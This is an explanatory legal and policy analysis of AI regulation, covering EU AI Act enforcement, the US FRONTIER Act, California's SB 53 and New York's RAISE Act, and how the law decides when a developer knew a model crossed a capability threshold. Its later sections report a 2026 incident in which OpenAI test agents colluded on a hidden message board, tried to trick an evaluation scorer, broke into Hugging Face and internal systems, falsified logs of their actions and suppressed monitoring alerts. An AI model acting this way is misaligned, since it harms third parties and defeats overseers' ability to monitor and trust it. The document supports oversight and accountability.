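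When documents are not enough, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. The Commission may request access to the model's weights and hosting infrastructure, as well as every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the company to learn which abilities they are testing.

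Under this power, the AI Office can run a test that a company is suspected of avoiding, whereas a court enforcing liability for statements can only penalise the company afterwards. The Office may do so only if the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks at EU level.

*Article 93* then allows the Commission to request risk-reducing measures if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a provisional finding that the provider has infringed the Act, whether or not the provider has placed the model in any tier.

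### The first months of enforcement

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

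On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about the recent incidents with OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was warning about powers the Commission holds and did not name any model it intended to recall.

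The Commission must know enough to suspect something before it can ask the right question. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. Outsiders can help the unit. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for people who work with AI providers, and a complaints procedure for companies that build products on someone else's model. An engineer who knows about an unreported score could use the anonymous channel. The Commission could then ask the provider a question so specific that the provider could hide the score only by answering falsely or incompletely.

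### A proposal in the US Congress

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte dated 22 July, would give part of the judgement to an outside body. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would see unredacted records and assess whether the developer was keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low, including risk from models the developer used only internally. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

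Two shorter deadlines would apply between those reports. If new information or emerging capabilities led the verifier to determine that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report this. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. A developer could not avoid either deadline by declining to make a designation.

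The verifier could be slow too, since both periods begin when it reaches a conclusion. The bill would discourage delay by taking away the verifier's licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. But the developer chooses and hires the verifier, and the bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Rules on conflicts of interest, which the department would still have to write, would matter a great deal.

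The verifier would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and it could conclude that they do without deciding whether the model is High. But it would also have to judge whether the developer had followed its framework, and an unexplained score above a threshold would be an obvious issue to raise.

Smaller frontier developers would have no verifier, but the bill would make some of their duties stricter than California's. They would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. That would include "loss of control" of a model even if nobody was hurt, but still not a high test score. The ban on false statements would cover only knowing violations in the transparency report. But it would prohibit a developer from conveying "a false impression" on any subject the report must cover, which covers half-truths more clearly than California's wording does.

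The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, whether or not the developer had designated it. The first order would have to be provisional and could last at most 45 days. A final order could follow, for up to 90 days at a time. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for frameworks. It might use that power to give developers a deadline for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the bill does not require it to.

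Along with these gains, the bill could override parts of the state laws. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. California and New York could argue that obligations already in force are not new. If that argument failed, they could no longer enforce their bans on false or misleading statements or their requirements that developers follow their own safety frameworks.

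### A deadline tied to the score

None of these texts contains the rule that would best fit a missing designation. Such a rule might require a developer to tell a regulator within 15 days whenever a model reaches a score that the developer's framework treats as a sign of a dangerous capability. The developer could report the score, explain that it suspected a faulty test, and give a date for the re-test, without having to say that the model was High.

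This answers the objection that a deadline would force companies to decide before the evidence is ready. It also limits the work required. Companies complain about the burden of European rules, and Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign the Code on the grounds that it restricts innovation. A full model report takes a lot of work, but a short notice of a result the company already has does not. Small firms could be allowed to give less detail, as they are under the Code.

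Over-reporting is a more serious worry. A company that feared a fine might send in every noisy result, and a unit of 36 people could miss the one that mattered. But few companies train frontier models, and their frameworks contain only a handful of thresholds. OpenAI already publishes results of this kind in its system cards, so sending them to a regulator would add very little work. The greater risk is that companies would set the threshold scores higher or replace them with vaguer criteria, though a regulator that sees every version of the framework would at least notice the change.

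Companies would also object that details of what a model can attack are useful to criminals and competitors, and that a regulator's files can leak. Regulators can reduce this risk by limiting who sees the reports. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover material sent under the Code, and the FRONTIER Act would restrict incident reports to officials who need them and exempt the verifiers' reports from freedom of information requests.

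But if the notice is confidential, the public has to trust the regulator to act on it. The Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. California requires a public report with every new frontier model. A confidential notice would work best in addition to such a report, since a developer that had already given the state a score would find it risky to publish a report implying that it had none.

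### The invented example under EU rules

Suppose the developer in the invented example has signed the Code and releases its model in the EU on the same dates. It would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the training run would pass 10^25 operations, which was probably months before the test. It would also have had to approve its framework by 27 March. If it already had a framework for earlier models, the AI Office would know before the test that 60% means High.

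When the model scores 64% on 1 March, no notification is due. Under the Code, a provider should look harder when a light test gives a worrying result, and a re-test with no date is hard to reconcile with that, but the developer has missed no deadline. The AI Office knows that the model exists and could ask for the results, but it might not think to do so in those weeks. Under the 15-day rule, the developer would have had to report the score by 16 March, four days before the model went into wide use inside the company.

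That internal use may not comply with the Code, because a signatory should not use a model until it has found the risks acceptable. But the model report is not due until release, so the AI Office would probably not learn of the problem in March.

The European rules differ most from California's in how they treat the release on 10 April. The developer would have to determine that the risks were acceptable and justify this to the AI Office, rather than simply write that its assessment "is continuing". It would also have to hand over the 64% score on the day of release, or about three weeks later if the AI Office agreed to a delay. If the developer argued that the test was flawed, the AI Office could run its own test or ask why the developer had not repeated the original.

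If the developer's justification relied on the model being below High, the designation on 1 July would require an updated report. The AI Office might well reply that there had been reasonable grounds to doubt that justification since 1 March.

Variant B has no score, so a deadline tied to scores would never start, and the duty to test matters more than the duty to notify. Help Net Security reports that cyber offence is among the risks the Commission expects providers of the most advanced models to address, and the Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations of the risks a provider identifies. If the model report contained no cyber evaluation, the AI Office would see that on 10 April, and the Commission could demand access to the model and run the missing test.

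## When a company counts as knowing that a threshold has been crossed

If a deadline runs from the developer's decision that a model is High, a developer that never makes that decision can't miss the deadline. Legislators can avoid this by running the deadline from the point when the company has the facts that should lead it to that decision, or would have them if it had made reasonable inquiries. Lawyers call this standard constructive knowledge, and under it the law treats a company as knowing that a threshold has been crossed even if its managers never drew that conclusion.

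What a company knew about a model's capabilities matters in California even though SB 53 sets no deadline for designations. A court deciding whether a transparency report was reasonable, or whether a developer should have determined a model's capability level before releasing it, will consider what the company knew and should have known at the time.

### What starts the clock in the state AI laws

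According to AGORA's copy of the act, SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The section does not define "discovering." A developer could argue that it discovers an incident only when it concludes that one has happened. But when California courts decide whether someone sued in time, they generally treat a person as having discovered a wrong once there was reason to suspect it. The Attorney General could ask for the same reading here, though judges developed it for victims, not for companies reporting on themselves.

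New York's wording has changed more than once. The act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, which AGORA also reproduces, gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after learning of it, or after learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. Under the agreed replacement described in her signing memo, as Davis Wright Tremaine quotes it, the 72 hours would start once the developer had "made or reached the determination" that an incident had occurred. Delaying the determination would therefore also have delayed the deadline.

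The final text, section 1422(3) of bill A9449 in the New York State Senate's copy, allows 72 hours either "from a determination" or from learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the version signed on 27 March in almost the same words.

Because "or" joins the two triggers, a developer could claim to have complied if it reported within 72 hours of its determination, however long it had known the facts. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would leave the reasonable-belief trigger with almost no effect. The drafters could have ruled it out by adding "whichever is earlier".

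All of these triggers concern incidents, not test scores. Yet both legislatures justified incident reporting partly by pointing to capabilities. They wrote in their findings that it helps the government to monitor "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" in frontier models. (The European Union's two-week deadline does apply before any harm, but it runs from training compute.)

A state government is most likely to learn of a worrying score before release through the confidential summaries of internal-use risk assessments. California lets a large developer set its own reasonable schedule for submitting these summaries, but in New York the office that administers the act must approve any schedule other than every three months.

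### The X-car case

American vehicle-safety law had a similar problem in the 1980s. On its face, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required a carmaker to tell the government and owners about a defect, and to repair the cars for free, only after the company itself had determined in good faith that the defect related to safety.

In August 1983, the US government sued General Motors over about 1.1 million of its 1980 "X-cars". It alleged that the rear wheels locked too early under braking, which could make drivers lose control, and that GM had determined this before production or should have. The Christian Science Monitor's *US accuses GM of lying about X-car brake defect* (1983) reported that the government wanted a recall and a $4 million fine. The government also accused GM of giving investigators false information, but the court reserved that claim for a separate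 trial.

In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1983), Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the US District Court for the District of Columbia refused GM's request to dismiss the case. He held that a manufacturer cannot escape its duties "by the expedient of declining ... to reach its own conclusion" about whether a defect affects safety. After the trial, he repeated the rule in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), holding that a carmaker has to notify and repair if it determined, or should have determined, that its vehicles had a safety-related defect.

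In late 1978, before GM had sold any of the cars, drivers on a new durability test reported that the rear wheels were locking early. Engineers at GM's Buick division inspected the cars and concluded that only one wheel had locked at a time, which they did not consider a safety problem. Senior managers heard about the reports in December and set up a task force of about 20 engineers and support staff. In January 1979, the task force unanimously recommended starting production on schedule, but also recommended three changes to the rear brakes that GM could make during production. The cars went on sale in April.

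The government still lost. After 113 days in court and 33 witnesses, Jackson found that it had proved neither a defect nor an unreasonable risk. Wheels can also lock because of a slippery road, worn tyres or the driver's steering, and X-cars were no more likely than other cars to be in skidding accidents. He wrote that GM's internal documents might have been convincing evidence of what the company knew if there had been a defect, but without one they showed only that brake engineers argue, "sometimes heatedly", about how brakes should work.

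The government also lost on appeal. In *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit contrasted the government's circumstantial evidence with the evidence in two earlier cases, in which wheels and steering parts had visibly broken.

In GM's best-known later case, the company agreed to let prosecutors charge it with scheming to conceal a deadly safety defect from its regulator (US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, 2015). Concealment is a more serious accusation than failing to reach a conclusion, and it is harder to prove. Jackson's rule is most useful when the government has no evidence of concealment and can show only that a company avoided deciding.

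Under 49 USC 30118, the Secretary of Transportation can also make an initial decision that a vehicle has a safety-related defect, based on the government's own testing or investigation, even if the carmaker will not decide. SB 53 gives no California official a similar power to decide that a model has reached High.

### Cyber incidents and "unreasonable delay"

In 2023, the SEC added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, on which listed companies report important events. It requires a company to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of determining that the incident is material. The deadline runs from the company's own determination, but the company must make that determination "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident.

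The SEC first proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable". Companies feared this would push them to draw conclusions before they had enough information. Gerding (2023), who then ran the SEC's corporate finance division, explained that the new wording addressed that concern.

Two of the SEC's examples of unreasonable delay would fit a dispute over a capability designation quite well. In one, the board committee responsible for the decision deliberately puts off its meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene. In the other, the company changes its procedures during an incident to delay the decision, perhaps by extending its deadlines for assessing severity or changing the criteria for telling management. A developer that postponed its advisory group's meeting until after a launch, or raised a threshold after seeing the score, would be doing much the same thing.

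Under the SEC's rule, a company does not need to know the full extent of a breach before it decides whether the breach is material. If intruders have copied large amounts of particularly important data, it may already know enough. A company can show good faith by following its normal practices.

The rule's weakness is that it sets no time limit, so a company whose normal practices are slow can take a long time. The SEC's release also describes a health-privacy rule that requires health organisations to notify patients of a data breach "without unreasonable delay" and no later than 60 days after discovering it.

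The SEC also gave companies that file late a limited safe harbour from fraud liability under Rule 10b-5, reasoning that managers have to judge materiality quickly. A company that files late has still broken the reporting rule, but the lateness alone does not make it liable for securities fraud.

### Product safety and the ten-day investigation

Companies must report evidence of a consumer product hazard whether or not they have concluded that the hazard exists. A manufacturer, distributor or retailer must "immediately" inform the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) when it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product on the market has a potentially hazardous defect or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. In its interpretation of this duty, the CPSC (2019) tells companies not to wait for certainty, and to report an unreasonable risk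 even if no final determination is possible.

"Immediately" means within 24 hours, according to Risk Management Magazine's *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (2026). A company that is unsure whether it must report may first investigate for up to ten business days, or longer if it can show that the extra time is reasonable.

The CPSC also treats a company as having information once the information reaches an employee who could reasonably be expected to understand its significance. It ordinarily allows at most five working days for the information to reach the chief executive. It counts the company as knowing whatever it would have learned by checking complaints with due care and investigating reasonably quickly. A company therefore still counts as knowing about bad results if its executives ask staff not to tell them.

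A company commits itself to very little by reporting. It can deny in the report that its product is defective, and the CPSC's staff then investigate and make a preliminary determination. This makes a short deadline easier to justify than under the vehicle-safety law, where a determination that the cars are defective also obliges the manufacturer to repair them.

### Whether a capability is like a defect

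No court has applied the X-car rule to an AI developer's capability threshold, and nobody seems to have published an argument for doing so. A good reason to hesitate is that crossing a threshold may depend on the company's own judgment, whereas a broken wheel or a stolen database exists whatever the company thinks. A developer with a framework like OpenAI's might argue that "High" means whatever its leadership judges to be High. If so, there is no crossing for the company to know about until the leadership has made that judgment.

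But the older fields also depend on judgment. To decide whether a car posed an unreasonable risk, Jackson considered how severe the possible harm was, how often it happened and what it would take to reduce it. Deciding whether a cyber breach is material takes judgment as well.

A defect also does not need to have hurt anyone. Guidance on automated driving technology from the US vehicle-safety regulator took the view that software can be defective before it has ever failed, if engineers know what causes the hazard (NHTSA, 2016). Whether the defect is related to safety depends on the harm it may do in future. A model that can carry out cyberattacks but has never carried one out is fairly similar.

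The remaining difference is that a carmaker cannot redefine "unreasonable risk", whereas an AI developer can largely choose what "High" means. A judge applying Jackson's rule to an AI company would have to ask when the company should have reached a conclusion under a document it wrote itself. That question is manageable if the document sets a numerical threshold, such as a score of 60% on a named test, but much harder if the document relies on the leadership's judgment.

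Uncertain tests also create a risk that the state will lose as the government did against GM. The state would have to prove that the model had the capability, and worried emails do not prove that. The state might have an easier time in one respect, because a developer can preserve a model exactly and experts can test the same version years later. But testing methods improve, and if experts in 2028 get a high score from a model released in 2026, they have shown what the model could do, but the developer may have had no way of finding that out at the time.

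A duty to report the score itself would avoid much of this difficulty, because the state would not have to prove what the model could do.

### Evidence that could fix a date

Test logs are the most precise evidence because they show when a test finished, and access records may show who opened the results. Under the CPSC's approach, a company counts as knowing once the score reaches someone able to understand it, which at an AI company would usually be the evaluator who ran the test.

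The state may not be able to count on finding those logs. New York's rewrite dropped a duty to keep test records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years, and SB 53 has no such duty either.

Internal forecasts can show that a company expected a model to cross a threshold. If planners wrote in January that the next model would probably reach the High threshold, the company had a reason to test early and to take a high score seriously. But the forecast does not prove that the model reached it.

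Staff warnings helped the government reconstruct what GM knew, because the test drivers' reports reached engineers in writing and then went up to senior managers. But GM's engineers had investigated those warnings and given reasons for thinking the problem was minor. An unanswered warning would be much stronger evidence against a company. An honest developer that distrusts a high score should therefore write down and date its reasons before it knows whether anyone will ask.

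Outside evaluations make it easier to show what a company knew, because the evaluator also keeps a copy of the results. The CPSC tells companies to study information from independent laboratories and government agencies when deciding whether to report. If a government testing body tells a developer on 5 March that its model completed a simulated attack, the developer will struggle to claim that it first learned of the capability in July.

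New safeguards can also be evidence of knowledge. The CPSC's list of relevant information includes safety-related design changes, and Jackson saw the three changes to the rear brakes as a sign of the GM task force's continuing concern. A developer that suddenly tightens monitoring of one model has probably seen something worrying. But courts should be cautious about relying on such evidence, because a company may take fewer precautions if it expects lawyers to use them against it.

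### The invented example under a "should have known" rule

In the invented example, the model scores 64% on 1 March, above the framework's threshold of 60%, and the developer designates it High on 1 July. The result of applying the triggers above to that threshold depends heavily on the wording.

| Trigger | When the clock would start | When a report would be due |
|---|---|---|
| "Discovering" (SB 53) | 1 March or 1 July, depending on how a court reads the word | 16 March or 16 July |
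| A determination (Hochul's memo) | 1 July | 4 July |
| A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief (final RAISE Act) | 1 March, if the earlier trigger counts | 4 March |
| A determination made without unreasonable delay (Form 8-K) | 1 July, but the delay could itself break the rule | Four business days after 1 July |
| Information that reasonably supports the conclusion (product safety) | 1 March, with up to ten business days to investigate | About 16 March |

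Under the product-safety approach, the developer should have reported the score before it put the model into wide internal use on 20 March. Ordering a re-test would have extended the deadline only briefly. If engineers had been building a replacement test because they found that the questions had leaked into the training data, the developer might have justified taking more than ten days, but it would have had to explain why it set no date.

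The missing date would also hurt the developer under a rule like the SEC's. If the developer normally repeats a doubtful test within a week, it had broken from its usual practice by the middle of March.

Under Jackson's rule, the state would have to show that the developer should have determined before the release on 10 April that the model was High. The framework defines High by a number, which the model exceeded, whereas the government had no such threshold to rely on against GM. The developer's best defence would be a cleaner test on which the same version of the model scored below 60%, though its designation in July suggests it has no such result.

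Under SB 53, a finding that the developer should have known in March that its model had crossed the threshold would matter mainly for judging what the developer did in April. The developer would find it harder to defend "is continuing" as a reasonable description of its assessment, or to argue that the High safeguards did not yet apply because it had not reached a conclusion.

In variant B, the developer never runs the test. A trigger like New York's would probably not be met, because it requires the developer to learn facts that support a reasonable belief. The CPSC's approach goes further and treats a company as knowing what a careful investigation would have found. But a company normally investigates for a reason, such as a complaint or an injury, and a developer that had received no warning could say that it had nothing to investigate.

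Few frontier developers could say that truthfully. By 10 April, employees in the example have been using the model widely for three weeks, and some of them have probably noticed what it can do. The previous model may have scored 57%, or the company may have forecast that this one would pass 60%. Any of these facts would give a careful developer a reason to run the test. If the developer had also promised the test in its framework, a court could treat it as knowing the result from the day it should have had that result, which would be no later than the release.

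The state would still need to prove what the result would have been. Its experts could run the test on the released version, and a score well above 60% would mostly settle the question. If the score were close to 60%, the court would have to guess what the developer would have seen in March, because small differences in the tools that testers give a model can change the result.

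## The Hugging Face attack, California's lawsuit and models that are never released

In the invented example, the developer has to publish a transparency report when it releases its model on 10 April. If it kept the model for its own staff, it would never have to publish one. A company can profit from a model it doesn't sell, for instance by using it to speed up research, and such a model can still do damage outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack. California sued over the attack in November.

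### What SB 53 requires for a model that stays inside

Testing by outsiders does not trigger a public report either. In AGORA's copy of the act, giving third parties access to a model does not count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it.

A large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, by default every three months. But the act does not require the developer to make such an assessment, and a developer that hasn't made one apparently has no summary to send.

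A developer's duty to follow its own framework partly fills this gap, because the framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. How much this duty helps depends on how firmly the developer has promised to test.

A developer can also put very little in a summary, because the act specifies what a transparency report must contain, including the results of assessments, but not what the summary must contain. The developer might argue that a cyber test measures what outsiders could do with the model, which is not a risk "resulting from internal use". That argument is weak in the invented example, because the test measures attacks that the model carries out without supervision, and the model could also carry them out from inside the company.

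Few people would see the summary. California's public records law does not apply to it, and the Office must limit access to staff who need it. The act requires the Office to review reports of critical safety incidents and, from 2027, to publish anonymised information about them every year, but it does not require either for the summaries.

Suppose the developer in the invented example never releases its model. If it sent its last summary at the end of February, it could wait until the end of May to tell the state about its 64% score from 1 March. Even then, it could write only that its assessment is continuing. Leaving out the score might make that sentence misleading, and the statement ban also covers confidential statements, but only a few officials would be able to notice the omission. In variant B, where the developer never runs the test, it might send no summary at all.

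### The attack

The test in July was ExploitGym, which measures how well models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to keep the models off the internet. Two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the other Internal Model 1 (IM1) and describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. IM1 is therefore probably large enough to be a frontier model under SB 53.

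OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to study how the models had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They already had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had got them.

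Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and obtained some internal data. They then gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network.

METR provides good evidence of what the agents did but much less evidence of what OpenAI knew. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They read over a thousand transcripts with the help of AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own detection and investigation. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR stated that unmarked redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

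For what the company knew, the main source is its own technical report, in which OpenAI sets out these events:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and those on call advised that the run did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline. The leaders who handled the problem did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.
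- On 7 July, cyber tests resumed.
- On 19 July, another alert led to a wider investigation. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and announced this on 21 July.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened. The company conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

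Under a "should have known" rule like the one for consumer products, the time limit could start running before 19 July, because information had already reached employees who might have understood it. But those employees had mostly seen agents going where they should not. That was a reason to investigate what the models could do, though it did not yet prove that either had crossed a particular capability threshold.

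### Whether IM1 was Critical

If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires either working exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems or "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

Four days after OpenAI announced the attack, Nolan reported that several AI safety experts thought the models had crossed this threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it "looks awfully like" the internal model met the criteria. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this, and whether it would have Critical safeguards in place before going any further. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project also thought the model met the criteria on a plain reading, because it had worked independently over a weekend, tried different lines of attack and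 combined several previously unknown flaws.

Johnston also acknowledged the best counterargument, which is that it is unclear whether the flaws in this attack covered "all severity levels", and the threshold might require something more serious, such as deep control over a computer's operating system. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold works.

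The case for Critical is stronger under the second definition, which does not mention severity levels. The agents had a test to pass, and they chose the target and worked out the attack themselves. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its disclosure of the incident that advanced models "can discover and exploit novel attack paths in real-world systems", which is close to the framework's wording.

OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face was not a hardened target, since the agents got in partly with credentials that users had left exposed online. It could also say that the attack showed what hundreds of agents could do together, with far more computing power than its customers get. The company wrote that the message board had amplified the agents' capabilities well beyond what any one of them might achieve alone. But the definition does not limit how many copies of a model may work together, and someone who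 stole the model could also run many copies.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson said the company was conducting a review with external advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report. On 28 July, OpenAI added that after the review it would take the matter to that committee and to the Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework.

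OpenAI does not seem to have announced what the advisory group concluded about IM1. On 7 August, it wrote that previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been assessed at High and not Critical, but it did not mention IM1 by name. On 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical and said this was the first model to receive that designation, so IM1 had not received it by then. The group may have found IM1 below the threshold, not reached a decision, or seen no point in deciding about a model no longer in use.

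OpenAI was much more open about Astra. It announced its concern the day after forming it, while the assessment was still preliminary, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was an upcoming product, whereas IM1 was a research model that had already attacked another company. If "cannot rule out" was the right standard for Astra, it is hard to see why OpenAI would not have applied it to IM1.

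The missing designation may have made little practical difference to how OpenAI handled IM1. The company deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. These steps are at least as strict as many that a Critical designation would require. But OpenAI could reverse them whenever it chose, whereas after a designation it would first have had to specify safeguards that met a Critical standard.

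The statement ban does not help much here. OpenAI made no public statement about IM1's level, and refusing to answer a journalist is not a statement about the model. The Attorney General could challenge the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol was at High, but would need evidence that the company's own assessment had found otherwise.

### Whether the attack was a "critical safety incident"

SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents applies whether or not the model is public. But an attack by hundreds of AI agents on another company does not easily fit the act's definition of such an incident.

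Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The agents had plainly escaped OpenAI's control, but nobody has reported an injury.

The definition also covers harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". This is more naturally read as requiring an actual catastrophe, and the damage to Hugging Face does not seem to have come near the $1 billion that the act requires. The Attorney General could still argue that the risk of a huge autonomous cyberattack had materialised on a small scale.

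The deception part of the definition fits best because it requires no injury or damage. It applies only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

METR found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small-scale. The agents falsified records that OpenAI's staff might need to find out what had happened. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer and not the company's monitors, but OpenAI ran the scorer too.

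The exclusion for evaluations probably does not protect OpenAI. The attack happened during an evaluation, but ExploitGym is designed to test whether models can exploit flaws in a target program, not whether they would falsify records of their actions.

It is harder to say whether the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions that nobody directed. It also stressed that it had switched off safeguards it uses in its products, so it could argue that the test revealed little about the risk from models with those safeguards. That argument is weak for IM1 because OpenAI used it only internally.

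If the attack was a critical safety incident and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, a report to the Office was due by 4 August. The announcement on 21 July was prompt, but a blog post is not the same as that report. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI filed one, because these reports are also exempt from the public records law.

Regulators elsewhere might not have learned more. The EU's Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Europe's reporting rules may not cover IM1, the model that carried out most of the attack. The AI Act's duties apply to companies that put a model on the market, and OpenAI never marketed IM1. It did sell GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rules might apply to that model's smaller part in the attack.

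### What California alleges

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. IBTimes UK dates a subpoena to October. There may have been more than one, since the state's complaint refers to "subpoenas". On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

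The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also cites a section of the Civil Code on ending public nuisances, which are harms that affect a community or a considerable number of people. Neither the caption nor the complaint's introduction mentions SB 53, and press accounts of the case report no separate claim under it.

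The state makes several allegations, none of which it has yet proved:

- OpenAI told users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments strong enough to contain them. The state calls these assurances misleading.
- OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and went on testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.
- Its agents also gained unauthorised access to other systems, including foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.
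- The company obstructed the investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In a statement quoted by CBS News, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK reports that these incidents were losses of control that OpenAI itself disclosed, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks.

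If the state still lacks the details of most of these incidents, SB 53's confidential reports have not fully informed the Attorney General. One reason may be the definition of a critical safety incident, which excludes a loss of control that hurts nobody unless the model also deceived its developer in the required way. Another may be that the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services rather than the Attorney General, although the office can pass them to appropriate state agencies.

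A later allegation may fit SB 53's definition better than the Hugging Face attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, Bonta noted that OpenAI had disclosed in October that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If any agent used deception to do this during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply.

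### What the older laws offer

The Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law both predate frontier AI, and neither depends on whether a developer has released a model or what capability level the developer has assigned it.

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must show | A breach of a listed duty, such as a misleading statement or a failure to follow the framework | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Harm to a community or a considerable number of people |
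| Minimum size of the danger | For statements about risk, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | None | No fixed amount |
| Exception for reasonable statements made in good faith | Yes, from the statement ban | No equivalent | Not relevant, because no statement is needed |
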